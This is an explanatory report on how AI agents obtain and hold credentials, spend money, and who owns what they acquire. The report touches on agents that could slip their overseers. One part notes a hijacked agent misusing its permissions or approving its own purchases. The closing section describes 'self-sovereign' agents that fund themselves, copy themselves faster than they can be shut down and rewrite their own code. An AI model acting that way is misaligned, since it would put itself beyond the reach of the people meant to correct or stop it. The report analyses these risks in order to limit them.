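Leaks make it more likely that someone will misuse a key that outlasts its task. The largest count of leaked secrets comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting them. The company scans public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) for text that looks like a key or password. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

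Kenney and colleagues caution that GitGuardian's figures aren't a complete count, because they depend on what its detectors recognise and how it handles duplicates. GitGuardian also revises its figures. It originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, which would make the increase about 20%. It has since recalculated earlier years with a better filter for false alarms, which probably explains the difference.

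Many leaked secrets keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. The company suggests that owners are afraid of breaking whatever depends on the key. Replacing a key can take a lot of work when there are copies in several projects and build systems.

GitGuardian also analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious software packages collected secrets from infected machines. It found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting the copy in one project folder would usually have left about seven others.

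*Keys on Doormats* (2026) analyzed 10 million popular websites instead of code and found 1,748 valid keys to 14 services. After the researchers contacted those affected, about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks. That is much faster than in GitGuardian's data, but removing a key from a web page doesn't stop someone who has already copied it from using it.

#### Leaks linked to AI coding tools

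GitGuardian found that in 2025, 3.2% of public commits listing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, then fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working without AI. These figures don't quite fit together, because the average for the year is higher than the peak month. The general pattern of a higher rate that later fell is more reliable than the exact numbers.

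The comparison also doesn't show that Claude Code was more careless per line of code. From April, its commits were about twice as long as those written by people alone, which could account for much of the difference. By the end of the year, the lengths had evened out too. GitGuardian suggests that a better model, released in September, helped. People may also have learned to use the tool more carefully. The method misses anyone who removed the co-author line.

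Configuration files for MCP servers are a clearer case of secrets that leaked because of agents, since these files exist to connect AI models to tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it checked. It partly blames setup guides that tell users to put the key directly in the file. GitGuardian also counted 1.28 million leaked keys to AI services, up 81% in a year, but this is weaker evidence because it shows that more people use those services, and people can leak such keys without an agent.

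Agents may also publish keys themselves. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The search found 572 strings from 101 agents that looked like API keys. A match doesn't prove that a key works, and some of the strings may have been examples or made up.

A company's own agents are more likely to come across stray keys in private code than in public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

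### The case against very short lifetimes

Even if an hour is better than 90 days, a shorter lifetime is not always better. With five-minute tokens, an eight-hour task would need 96 in a row, and each renewal takes time. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* presents five-minute tokens as workable if agents can finish their transactions quickly. A token that expires between two steps of a payment or a database change could leave the work half done.

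Outages of the server that issues tokens are a further problem. If it is down for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute tokens loses access before the server returns. If agents use one-hour tokens and renew them at the last moment, about one in six loses access. Renewing early is a fairly easy fix. An agent that replaces its one-hour token every 30 minutes always has at least 30 minutes left when an outage starts.

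People also tire of approving requests. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead users to grant broad permission once and have the system remember it, which defeats the purpose of a short token lifetime. They suggest reserving fresh approval for actions with serious consequences, such as payments and deletions. Tokens for routine work can renew without approval.

An agent that can renew a five-minute token forever effectively has permanent access, and so does a thief who steals the credential the agent uses to renew it. The best solution is to limit how long the agent can keep renewing. If tokens last an hour and the agent can renew them for at most a day, a company that starts 40 tasks a day has about 40 renewable grants at any time. If it instead gave each task a key that lasted 90 days, it would have about 3,600 active keys. Renewal also lets the issuer check whether anything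 has changed. Parecki and colleagues recommend that the identity provider use current information about the employee and current company rules when an application presents a refresh token.

A short lifetime does little to protect a token from malicious software, which can use the token within seconds of finding it. Binding the token to a private key is a better defence, because anyone who uses the token must also prove they hold the key. Parecki and colleagues' draft allows this but doesn't require it.

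Even a well-chosen lifetime is a guess about how long the task will take. If an agent finishes in ten minutes, its one-hour token still works for another 50 minutes unless someone cancels it. For most tasks, a reasonable compromise seems to be a token that lasts about an hour and can be renewed before it expires, up to a fixed final deadline.

### Brokers that keep the secret from the agent

Kenney and colleagues describe a broker that their company, Corvic AI, sells. The agent chooses a connection, such as the one for GitHub, and sends a request without a key. The broker adds the key outside the agent's environment, and only if the request is going to the address set for that connection.

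In September 2026 the seller ran 16 checks on the broker. The agent's code made a successful request to GitHub, then searched its own settings and files for the key. It also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and to an unrelated service. The key didn't appear anywhere, and all 16 checks passed. This was a small test by the seller, and it didn't cover a destination that an attacker controlled or a website that redirects the request elsewhere.

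Another connection failed because the broker sent the key for an economic data service in the wrong part of the request, so the service rejected it. The key stayed secret, but the agent couldn't do its work. Someone in a hurry might then paste the key into the conversation after all.

A broker also doesn't reduce what a key permits, so an attacker who never sees the key may still be able to trick the agent into deleting a database. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to rate eight threats on a scale up to 25. With the broker, their rating for secrets pasted into a conversation fell from 25 to 4, but their rating for excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

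Derived credentials are another gap. If an agent uses the broker to ask a hosting service for a new key, the service includes the key in its reply, and the agent then holds the key itself unless the broker removes it.

Keeping so many secrets in one place also makes it a target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024 the company disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications and advised them to replace their keys.

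Consumers can now get something similar. In October 2026 the password manager company 1Password (2026) announced a product that signs personal agents in to websites. When an agent reaches a sign-in form, the user sees which password it is requesting and why, and approves the request on their own device. 1Password then fills in the form without showing the agent the password. Once signed in to the user's account, the agent could create an API key from the settings page, unless the website requires the password again.

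### Keys held in hardware

Ganesan proposed a different approach in November 2026, based on passkeys. A passkey is a private key that a person's device stores, often in secure hardware, and uses to sign in to one website. The browser checks the website's address, so a fake site can't use the key. But a person has to approve each sign-in, for example by touching a fingerprint sensor, which makes passkeys impractical for an agent working alone.

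In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an end date. When the agent requests an action, the software running it reads the service's address from the actual connection. The authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request, and the service returns a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

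An agent's key on a laptop lasts until the mandate expires or someone revokes it, while a key in the cloud lasts for one task. An agent that moves from the laptop to the cloud gets a new key there, under a mandate that can't allow more or last longer than the original. Malware can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, which would have helped against the token theft in the Shai-Hulud attacks.

Malware on the same machine could still request signatures from the authenticator. The authenticator is supposed to reject requests from any program it didn't launch, but Ganesan acknowledges that some operating systems make this hard to check. An agent that follows malicious instructions could also misuse any service its mandate covers. If the mandate lets the agent create ordinary API keys, those keys could outlast the mandate and work from any machine.

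Ganesan hasn't yet built a full version. The design builds on existing methods, including ID-JAG, but its full benefit would depend on services supporting it. If a service supports none of those methods, the authenticator would use a broker and ordinary tokens instead.

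## Giving an agent money to spend

An agent with a key can use an account, but to buy something it also needs money of its own or a way to charge someone else. Payment methods differ in who approves a payment and in how much a later session could still spend. For example, a later session couldn't spend anything with a single-use card that has already been used, but it could spend whatever is left in a wallet.

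### Single-use virtual cards

An agent with a card number can pay at most online shops. A virtual card is a card number without a physical card. Link, Stripe's service for saving payment details, can issue one for each purchase, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*. Suppose a user has connected an agent to their Link account and asks it to buy a $35 book.

1. The agent sends Link a spend request with the shop, the amount and at least 100 characters of explanation.
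2. The user has 30 minutes to approve the request on Link's website or in its app.
3. Link issues a card for the purchase, and the agent enters the number in the shop's form.

The card works only once, and the agent never sees the user's real card number. If delivery raises the price to $40, the agent has to get approval again. In Stripe's example, the card stops working 12 hours after the request, even though its printed expiry date is three years away. Link can also limit what a user's agents spend per transaction, per day and per 30 days.

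An approved spending request can outlast the session that made it. By default, Stripe's tool stops waiting for approval after ten minutes, but the user may still approve the purchase after that. A later session could list the active requests, find the approved one and collect the card. An agent that controls a browser where the user is signed in to Link might also be able to approve its own requests, so it is safer for the user to approve them on a separate phone.

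The agent's connection to Link also lasts after the purchase. This matters little while the user has to approve every purchase, because a later session can only request one. But Hill's April 2026 announcement of the service, *Giving agents the ability to pay*, said Stripe planned to let users set spending limits and choose when agents can buy without approval. A later session could then spend money through a forgotten connection.

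Some shops that use Stripe's checkout accept a Link Pay Token instead of a card number. The token lasts at most 30 minutes, but in Stripe's example the agent uses it to buy a subscription. The shop would need to charge the user again at each renewal, so the token's expiry presumably doesn't stop later charges.

### Payment tokens

A shared payment token, which Stripe Projects uses, lets an agent give a seller limited permission to charge the user's card or bank account. In a demonstration at the AI Engineer conference, the token allowed up to $25 and was valid for 30 days. When the seller tried to charge $50, Stripe rejected the payment.

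Thirty days is a long time for a token to stay valid for one purchase. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, a token stops working when it expires, someone revokes it, charges reach its limit or the seller marks it as resolved. This suggests that a seller who had charged $20 could charge another $5 within the 30 days if the limit allowed it. Stripe has the agent set the limit to the exact price, which would leave nothing to charge later.

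OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol can limit the permission to a particular checkout. The example in its *Delegate payment* allows a single payment of up to $100 to one seller, for one checkout session and until a set date. The seller couldn't charge the rest of the $100 for a different order.

OpenAI used the protocol for Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products in ChatGPT, but retired the feature in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Instant Checkout was prone to errors and that few merchants adopted it because of OpenAI's fee.

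### Signed mandates

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses one mandate to show the seller that the agent may place the order and another to show the payment companies that it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary software has to check the signatures and conditions.

If the user is present, they see the final order and approve it. Otherwise, they approve an open mandate in advance. This mandate sets conditions and contains the agent's public key. When the agent finds something suitable, it uses the matching private key to sign a closed mandate for that purchase. The company that supplies the payment details checks the purchase against the user's conditions before releasing those details.

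In the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user gives the agent an open mandate to spend up to $200 at one shop within one hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed mandate for $199. Nobody else can use the open mandate, even during that hour, unless they have a copy of the agent's private key.

An open mandate can also allow repeated payments, such as one a month for 12 months. If each payment is limited to $20, the agent may spend up to $240 over the year. The number of payments and the end date are both optional, so a carelessly written mandate could last much longer than the task. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

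A total budget works only if someone adds up the earlier payments. Under AP2, an agent is also not supposed to present another open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule is meant to prevent it from approving several orders with the same mandate, but a faulty or hijacked agent might ignore it, so the payment companies need their own records.

Visa and Mastercard have a related method called agentic network tokens. According to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Stripe obtains such a token from the card network and shares it with the agent, which can use it at any seller that accepts the network's cards. The token is supposed to match the customer's intent, but intent is harder for a computer to check than a maximum price. A token that outlasts its task is also more useful to a later session if it works at many sellers instead of one.

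Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026 that they would bring agent payments to ChatGPT. Users would be able to set spending caps, restrict sellers and require approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and disputed charges. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* adds that Visa would bind each card credential to a specific agent, which should make a stolen credential harder to use.

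### Payments attached to web requests

Cards work poorly for purchases that cost a fraction of a cent, such as a single request to a database. The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created, lets an agent pay for each request separately. Its name comes from 402, the web's code for "Payment Required". Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* explains that websites already used the code but had no standard way to state a price or accept payment.

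*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent pays for a resource. The agent requests the resource and gets back a 402 response with the payment terms. It then signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in the stablecoin USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. A company acting as a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, and pays the network's fee.

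When an agent pays from its own wallet, nobody has to approve each payment. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller, and the seller gets no permission to charge again. Only the money left in the wallet outlasts the task, and the wallet's balance is the main limit on what the agent can spend. At $0.001 per request, a wallet containing $10 would pay for 10,000 requests.

The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe developed with the blockchain company Tempo, also attaches payments to web requests, but it can use shared payment tokens, which don't require the agent to hold any money.

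### Three kinds of wallet

#### A wallet under a person's account

In August 2026, Cloudflare announced a design that splits a customer's money between two kinds of wallet (Papper, *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*). The customer can add or remove funds in an Account Wallet and create a Virtual Wallet for each agent, which the agent operates with an API key. The customer can set an allowance, a list of permitted sellers and a maximum size for each transaction. An agent that reaches its limit can ask a person for more.

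The API key itself outlasts the task. A later session that finds it could spend the rest of the allowance with a permitted seller, unless the owner takes back the money or cancels the key.

InfoQ (2026) points out that Cloudflare's limits can't depend on how one payment relates to another. For example, they can't stop an agent from paying two sellers for the same thing within an hour, or require approval only for the first purchase from a new seller. Also, if an agent with $5 left sends two $4 payments at once, both could go through unless Cloudflare records the first before checking the second.

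#### A contract wallet that the owner can take back

A contract wallet is a program on a blockchain that holds money and controls who can move it. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes one for the TON blockchain. The agent creates its own private key, called the operator key, and the user opens a wallet that makes payments signed with that key. The user's own wallet stays separate and owns the new one.

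The owner can withdraw the money, or replace or remove the operator key. Once the key is replaced or removed, a later session that finds it can't spend anything. Until then, the agent controls the whole balance and could empty the wallet before the owner notices, so TON advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose.

#### A wallet whose key the agent holds

An agent that holds the key to a self-custody wallet can spend everything in it, and a person who also has the key can only try to move the money first. If only the agent has the key, its principal cannot recover the money without the agent's help. If the key file were lost, no one could reach the money.

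MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) suggests keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that other programs can't read. The agent sends payment requests, and the enclave signs only those that meet rules such as a daily limit. However, the design lets the agent's software export the key. The owner should block that option, because an agent with the key could make payments that break the rules.

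### Which of these work now

Several of these methods are still only designs. The table shows each method's latest known status, who approves payments, and what remains after the task ends.

| Method | Who approves a payment | What can remain after the task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link's single-use cards | The user, for each purchase | An approved but unused card; the agent's connection to Link | Works for US and Canadian customers |
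| Link without approval for each purchase | The user, in advance | A connection that can spend money | Planned as of April 2026 |
| Shared payment tokens | The user, in Link; Stripe Projects can use its limit instead | Any unused amount until the token expires | Works in both; Stripe's guide for sellers calls it a private preview |
| AP2 mandates | The user, for each order or in advance | Permission until the mandate ends | Specification and sample code |
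| Visa payments in ChatGPT | The user, within chosen limits | Depends on the limits | Announced in June 2026 |
| x402 | The agent, by signing | The wallet's balance | Works |
| Cloudflare Wallets | The agent, within the owner's limits | The balance and an API key | Users can claim names; payments are to follow |
| TON contract wallet | The agent | The balance and an operator key | Unaudited preview for developers |
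| Self-custody wallet | Whoever holds the key | The balance and the private key | Works |

Link is the furthest along for ordinary shopping. In September 2026, Stripe announced that Muse, Meta's personal agent, could use Link to pay for purchases in the United States. Muse users still approve the total each time. Link also handles payments for two other agents, Grok Bot and Instinct.

AP2 may change before companies adopt it widely. According to AP2's website, working groups at FIDO, the industry association behind passkeys, will continue to develop the standard.

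Cloudflare is still rolling out its payment products for AI agents. When it announced its wallets in August, users could claim a name for one but couldn't yet add or spend money, according to The Block's *Cloudflare kicks off stablecoin wallet rollout for AI agents to pay* (2026). Its Monetization Gateway, which lets websites charge agents through x402, is further along, and Cloudflare says that some businesses already use it. On 30 September the gateway was still in closed beta, open only to eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, according to Grigera Naón's *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (2026).

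### What a three-day job can cost over a year

Suppose a charity asks an agent to analyse a survey, and the work takes three days. The agent signs up with six providers through Stripe Projects, each with a limit of $100 a month. It starts a $20 monthly subscription with one of them and uses free plans at the other five. It also receives a self-custody wallet containing $10 and spends $3.40 on data through x402. The job has cost $23.40 by the time everyone moves on to other work.

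The subscription renews 11 more times in the first year, so the charity pays $240 for something it needed for three days. The wallet still contains $6.60, which a later session can spend if it finds the key. The six providers also have permission to charge up to $100 a month each, or $7,200 in total over the year, although the charity has agreed to pay only the $240.

A single limit for all six providers would reduce the $600. Dakota, a payments company, requires a cap on the total amount or number of payments when a customer adds a payee to an agent's spending rules.

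But even a total limit of $20 a month would allow the subscription to renew indefinitely. The charity has to cancel the subscription to stop it. A limit of one payment would at least make the second charge fail.

### Balances, permissions and obligations

The charity has three kinds of leftovers, and each needs a different remedy. An unspent balance is money already set aside, such as the $6.60. A standing permission lets a seller or an agent take more money later, up to some limit. An obligation is a commitment to pay, such as the subscription.

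Ending an agent's permission to pay doesn't end the customer's obligation to the seller. Lago, which makes billing software, explains that a charge fails if the payment token has expired or reached its limit, and that the seller needs a new token to keep collecting. The seller may then close the account or send the customer a bill. A seller also can't charge a single-use card for a subscription's second month, but the customer may still owe the money under the subscription's terms.

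Cancelling a subscription may leave the agent's permission to spend in place. If the charity cancels its plan but leaves the provider connected with a $100 limit, the agent could start another plan there in a later session. The table shows how common controls affect each kind of leftover.

| Control | Unspent balance | Standing permission | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small deposit | Limits it, unless more money comes in | Limits payments from that wallet only | No effect |
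| A maximum per payment | No effect | Limits each payment but not the total | Blocks a charge only if it's too large |
| A monthly allowance | No effect on money already there | Limits each month, then starts again | Allows renewals that fit within it |
| A list of permitted sellers | Limits where it can go | Limits who can receive money | No effect with a seller on the list |
| An expiry date or revocation | Doesn't return the money | Ends it | Future charges may fail, but the debt can remain |
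| Withdrawing the money | Removes it | Prevents payments until someone adds more | No effect |
| Cancelling with the seller | Returns money only if there's a refund | May leave it in place | Ends it on the seller's terms |

A single-use card is the safest choice for a short job if the seller accepts cards and a person can approve the purchase. If the agent has to make many small payments on its own, a wallet with a small balance that the owner can withdraw is better. In both cases, someone still has to check whether the agent signed up for anything that renews.

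### When money comes in

A small deposit limits an agent's balance only if nobody else adds to it. An agent can also earn money, for instance by selling data or answering questions for a fee. According to Cloudflare's draft documentation, its wallets can "send, receive, and hold stablecoins", and its Monetization Gateway lets eligible customers charge fees. Anyone who knows the address of an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can also send money to it, even if the agent has done nothing for them.

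A wallet's balance is the money deposited plus the money received, minus the money spent. A spending cap limits only the money spent. Suppose a wallet starts with $10, and the agent earns $8 a week but can spend at most $5 a week. The balance grows by at least $3 a week, so after 52 weeks the wallet contains at least $10 + (52 × $3) = $166. A lower cap would raise that minimum.

The cap still limits how fast a later session can spend that money. The TON wallet has no such cap, so the agent could spend all $166 at once. TON's advice to deposit only what the owner can afford to lose doesn't cover money from other people.

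Whoever owns the earnings, the way to limit an agent's balance is to move anything above a chosen amount to a wallet the agent can't use. Cloudflare's three announced limits don't include such a transfer, although a company could build one separately. The owner of a TON wallet can withdraw the extra money by hand. With a self-custody wallet, the agent or someone else who has the key must move it.

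Most sellers on x402 have earned very little so far. In a catalogue that Coinbase runs to help agents find paid services, Ling and colleagues found 624 advertised recipients that had received a payment on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. Half had earned less than about $4 in total, and only 97 had earned at least $100. These figures include services that people run.

### How much agents actually spend

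Ling and colleagues also made the most detailed count of x402 payments. They found 136.7 million payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each. They counted USDC transfers that carried a particular marker and came through a known facilitator.

Most of these payments never reached an independent seller. Ling and colleagues traced where wallets got their money and where it went afterwards, then sorted the payments into three groups.

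| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money stayed in a closed group of linked wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: the payment stayed within a group of linked wallets, but some of the group's money went elsewhere | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% |

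In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments, almost all to themselves. Another operator, lnpay, gave money to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments back to lnpay. lnpay then returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had supplied it. Internal payments like these don't show that an agent bought something from an independent seller. They aren't necessarily fake, though, because a company that manages wallets for its customers might also move money between them.

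Only $187,861 of the unattributed money, or about $670 a day, went to services in Coinbase's catalogue. The real total could be much higher, since some private services aren't listed there. Ling and colleagues put the upper limit at $20.3 million, which includes every payment they couldn't show to be fictitious.

Inflating the number of payments is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000. Some public rankings list services by their number of payments, which gives operators a reason to make more of them. Volume fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, although some large operators were also winding down around that time.

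The number of wallets is no better as a measure of adoption. Active paying wallets fell from about 175,000 in October 2025 to under 15,000 in January 2026, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. One operator can control hundreds of wallets, and the blockchain doesn't show whether an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person controls a wallet.

Other published totals also need careful reading. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, notes that one public tracker of x402 payments includes tests and repeated calls in its count. Cloudflare reported sending automated visitors more than a billion 402 responses a day, but these only request payment.

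There is no comparable count for virtual cards. Stripe says Link has more than 300 million users and more than a million businesses accept it. Those figures cover everyone who uses Link, so they don't show how often agents have bought anything with it.

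## Deciding who owns what the agent acquires

An agent can open an account in an employee's name, pay with the employer's card and save the key where a contractor will find it. The question of who owns the account then has more than one answer, because four things can belong to different people.

Legal title is the right a court would recognise, which for an account is usually a contractual right to use the service. The name on the account is the one in the service's records. Control is the practical ability to use the account, move its money or close it, and comes from holding a credential. Liability for the bill is the duty to pay it. Someone who signs up by hand for their own use normally has all four.

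Suppose Maya asks an agent to put her own website online, and it opens a hosting account with her email address and card. She has legal title to the account, it's in her name and she owes the bill, but she shares control with the agent and anyone else who copies the account's access key. A stranger with the key could delete the site, though a court wouldn't treat the account as the stranger's property.

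If the agent opens an anonymous account instead, nobody owns the account until someone claims it, though Maya presumably still owns the text and pictures on the site.

Now suppose Maya works for a charity and the website is for her job. If she signed in with her personal email address, the charity may own an account that it can't get into after she leaves.

A self-custody wallet has no owner's name on it. The blockchain shows which key can move the money but not who has a right to it, so a thief who copies the key can move all of the money without legally owning it.

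| Case | Legal title | Name on the account | Control | Liability for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account opened for a user | The user | The user | The user, the agent and anyone with the key | The user |
| Unclaimed anonymous account | Nobody yet | None | The service and whoever has the key or claim link | Usually nothing to pay, but the user is probably bound by the terms |
| Account opened by an employee's agent | Usually the employer, if it was for work | The employee or the employer | Whoever can sign in or has the key | Usually the employer, if the employee had authority to buy |
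| Self-custody wallet | Whoever has a right to the money | None | Whoever has the private key | No bill for the wallet; the user for purchases made with it |

### Contracts that nobody read

Who owns what an agent acquires usually depends on whether a person is bound by an agreement that only their software processed. In the United States, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted and nearly all states have adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review.

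Section 14 covers contracts that such programs make. Under Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. So if Maya's agent accepts a hosting company's terms while everyone is asleep, and the company's computers open the account, there can be a valid contract. Ordinary contract law still determines its terms. The Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that from the circumstances, and telling an agent to sign up for something online would presumably be enough.

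According to the Act's official comments, the user is bound because an electronic agent is a tool, and a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own. The law on human agents, such as employees and brokers, is different. American agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, so a program can't be either, even if it is called an "AI agent". An employee who buys something without permission may have to pay for it personally, but a program can't be made to pay, so the seller will seek payment from the person who used it.

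The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They suggested that courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to account for those abilities. A court could therefore treat an AI agent today differently from the ordering systems of 1999.

#### Purchases the user didn't expect

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted more detailed rules in July 2024 and published them with an official guide as the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but it shows how lawmakers are approaching the problem.

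The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the model law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the website example, all three point to Maya, even if another company runs the agent and she never knew which hosting service it chose. She might still have a claim against the company running the agent if the agent's design was faulty. If she was working for the charity, agency law determines whether she bound the charity too.

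A surprising result doesn't change whose action it was. But an optional article of the model law prevents the other side from relying on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose Maya wants two domains and a fault makes her agent order 200. To the seller, this may look like an ordinary bulk order, so the article probably wouldn't help her. If the agent agreed to pay $20,000 for a domain that normally costs $20, the seller should have suspected a mistake and probably couldn't hold her to the price. The same test applies when an outsider interferes with the system, so someone whose agent was hijacked might still owe money to an honest seller. Other rules, such as the ordinary law of mistake, could help the buyer.

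#### Services that forbid automated sign-up

Neither text gives agents a right to open accounts. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it, but according to UNCITRAL's guide, it can be invalid for other reasons, including a contractual requirement that a human take part. A service whose terms require a human to sign up could therefore refuse to honour an account that an agent opened. The user could then lose the account and everything in it, even if they had never seen the terms, and couldn't excuse the breach by blaming the software.

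Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute hasn't yet approved. The institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

### What courts and regulators have left open

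Attributing an agent's action to a person or company doesn't settle what they owe. That is usually easy to work out for a hosting bill, but harder when the agent causes damage, especially if one company supplied the model, another ran the agent and a third gave it instructions.

As of April 2026, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond what its principal authorised. Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and the US government began a standards initiative in February. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that none of the instruments they reviewed solves the problem of accountability when one agent delegates work to another.

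Courts have so far looked for a person or company to hold responsible. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a federal case in Florida over a teenager's suicide. In 2025 the judge allowed product liability claims to proceed against a chatbot's developers and didn't treat the chatbot as a legal actor. This was an early ruling about an injury, so it offers only indirect guidance on who owns an account or a wallet.

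#### Identity checks

Banks have to identify their customers, and for a company they generally also ask who owns or controls it. An agent can't pass these checks as itself. It can operate a bank account, but the holder will be a person or an organisation. The identity checks that Stripe may run on a platform's customers have a similar effect.

Such checks make it easier to find someone to hold responsible. They show much less reliably who is using the account later, because an agent with the customer's sign-in details may look just like the customer. Some companies now try to verify the software as well. Otsuka and colleagues describe Vouched's Know Your Agent product, which is modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. They also list draft Chinese rules on virtual humans that would prohibit bypassing authentication.

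A self-custody wallet requires no identity check, so Qu and colleagues expect agents that support themselves to rely on cryptocurrency. An identity check may happen only when someone exchanges the cryptocurrency for money in a bank.

### A named person for every agent

An organisation can require every agent to have a named person responsible for it, even before the law decides who is responsible. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in a company's directory, does this by separating technical work from responsibility for the agent's purpose.

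An owner is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. A sponsor is a person or group responsible for deciding whether the company still needs the agent and what access it should have. Owners are optional, but every agent identity must have at least one sponsor when it is created, and so must every blueprint, the template a company uses to create agent identities. An agent can also have a manager, who can request access for it but can't change or delete it.

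Suppose the charity sets up an agent to pay invoices, with a programmer as its owner and the head of finance as its sponsor. If the agent starts paying the wrong people, the head of finance can disable it without knowing how its credentials work. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who can turn it back on. In one passage only an owner can, but another lists enabling agents among a sponsor's powers. A company should test whether a sponsor can do this before it has to disable an agent in an emergency.

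If an employee creates an agent and names no sponsor, the employee automatically becomes the sponsor. Microsoft makes an exception for administrators of the agent system, so that they aren't responsible for every agent they set up. When software creates an agent with no employee involved, the software has to name a sponsor. These rules make it difficult to create an agent with no one responsible for it, but some sponsors may not realise they have the job.

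#### When the sponsor moves or leaves

Naming a sponsor at creation doesn't help much if that person leaves six months later. Microsoft tells organisations to maintain sponsorship so that someone takes over when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. Replacing a sponsor is a separate task from removing the former sponsor's access.

Making a group the sponsor can make the handover easier. If the group's membership follows the company's staff records, a new head of finance can become a sponsor as soon as the records change. But every member has a sponsor's powers, and an agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including five groups. With that many, each may assume someone else is paying attention. Naming one person as sponsor, with a small group as backup, seems safer.

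Even a diligent sponsor may not know about an agent's outside accounts. Entra records the agent's identity, sponsor and access. If the agent opens an account with a hosting company, that company keeps its own customer record and keys. Disabling the agent in Entra wouldn't by itself cancel a key the agent had created with the hosting company. The charity should therefore list each outside account beside the agent's sponsor, with the account's legal owner and the person who pays the bill.

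### Agents meant to pay their own way

A sponsor makes sense for an agent that works for an organisation, but some developers want agents that earn money, pay for their own computing and keep running without anyone's help. Qu and colleagues call these self-sovereign agents and describe four levels of independence.

At the first level, a person supplies the accounts and money and can stop the agent by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs, but the company hosting it can still shut it down. At the third, it can start copies of itself on other companies' computers faster than anyone shuts them down. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its own methods and code when conditions change.

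An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue is at least as high as its operating costs over some period:

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent might earn only slightly more than it costs to run. Qu and colleagues give the example of a developer who reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also note that the maker of another system put its running cost at about $1 an hour in some configurations. At those rates, an agent running nonstop would spend $168 a week and have $32 left for other costs. But the two figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

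Qu and colleagues also cite a test in which an agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects successfully. That result is from 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The more lasting problem may be that few tests measure revenue and costs together, so an agent can finish a job at a loss without the test showing it.

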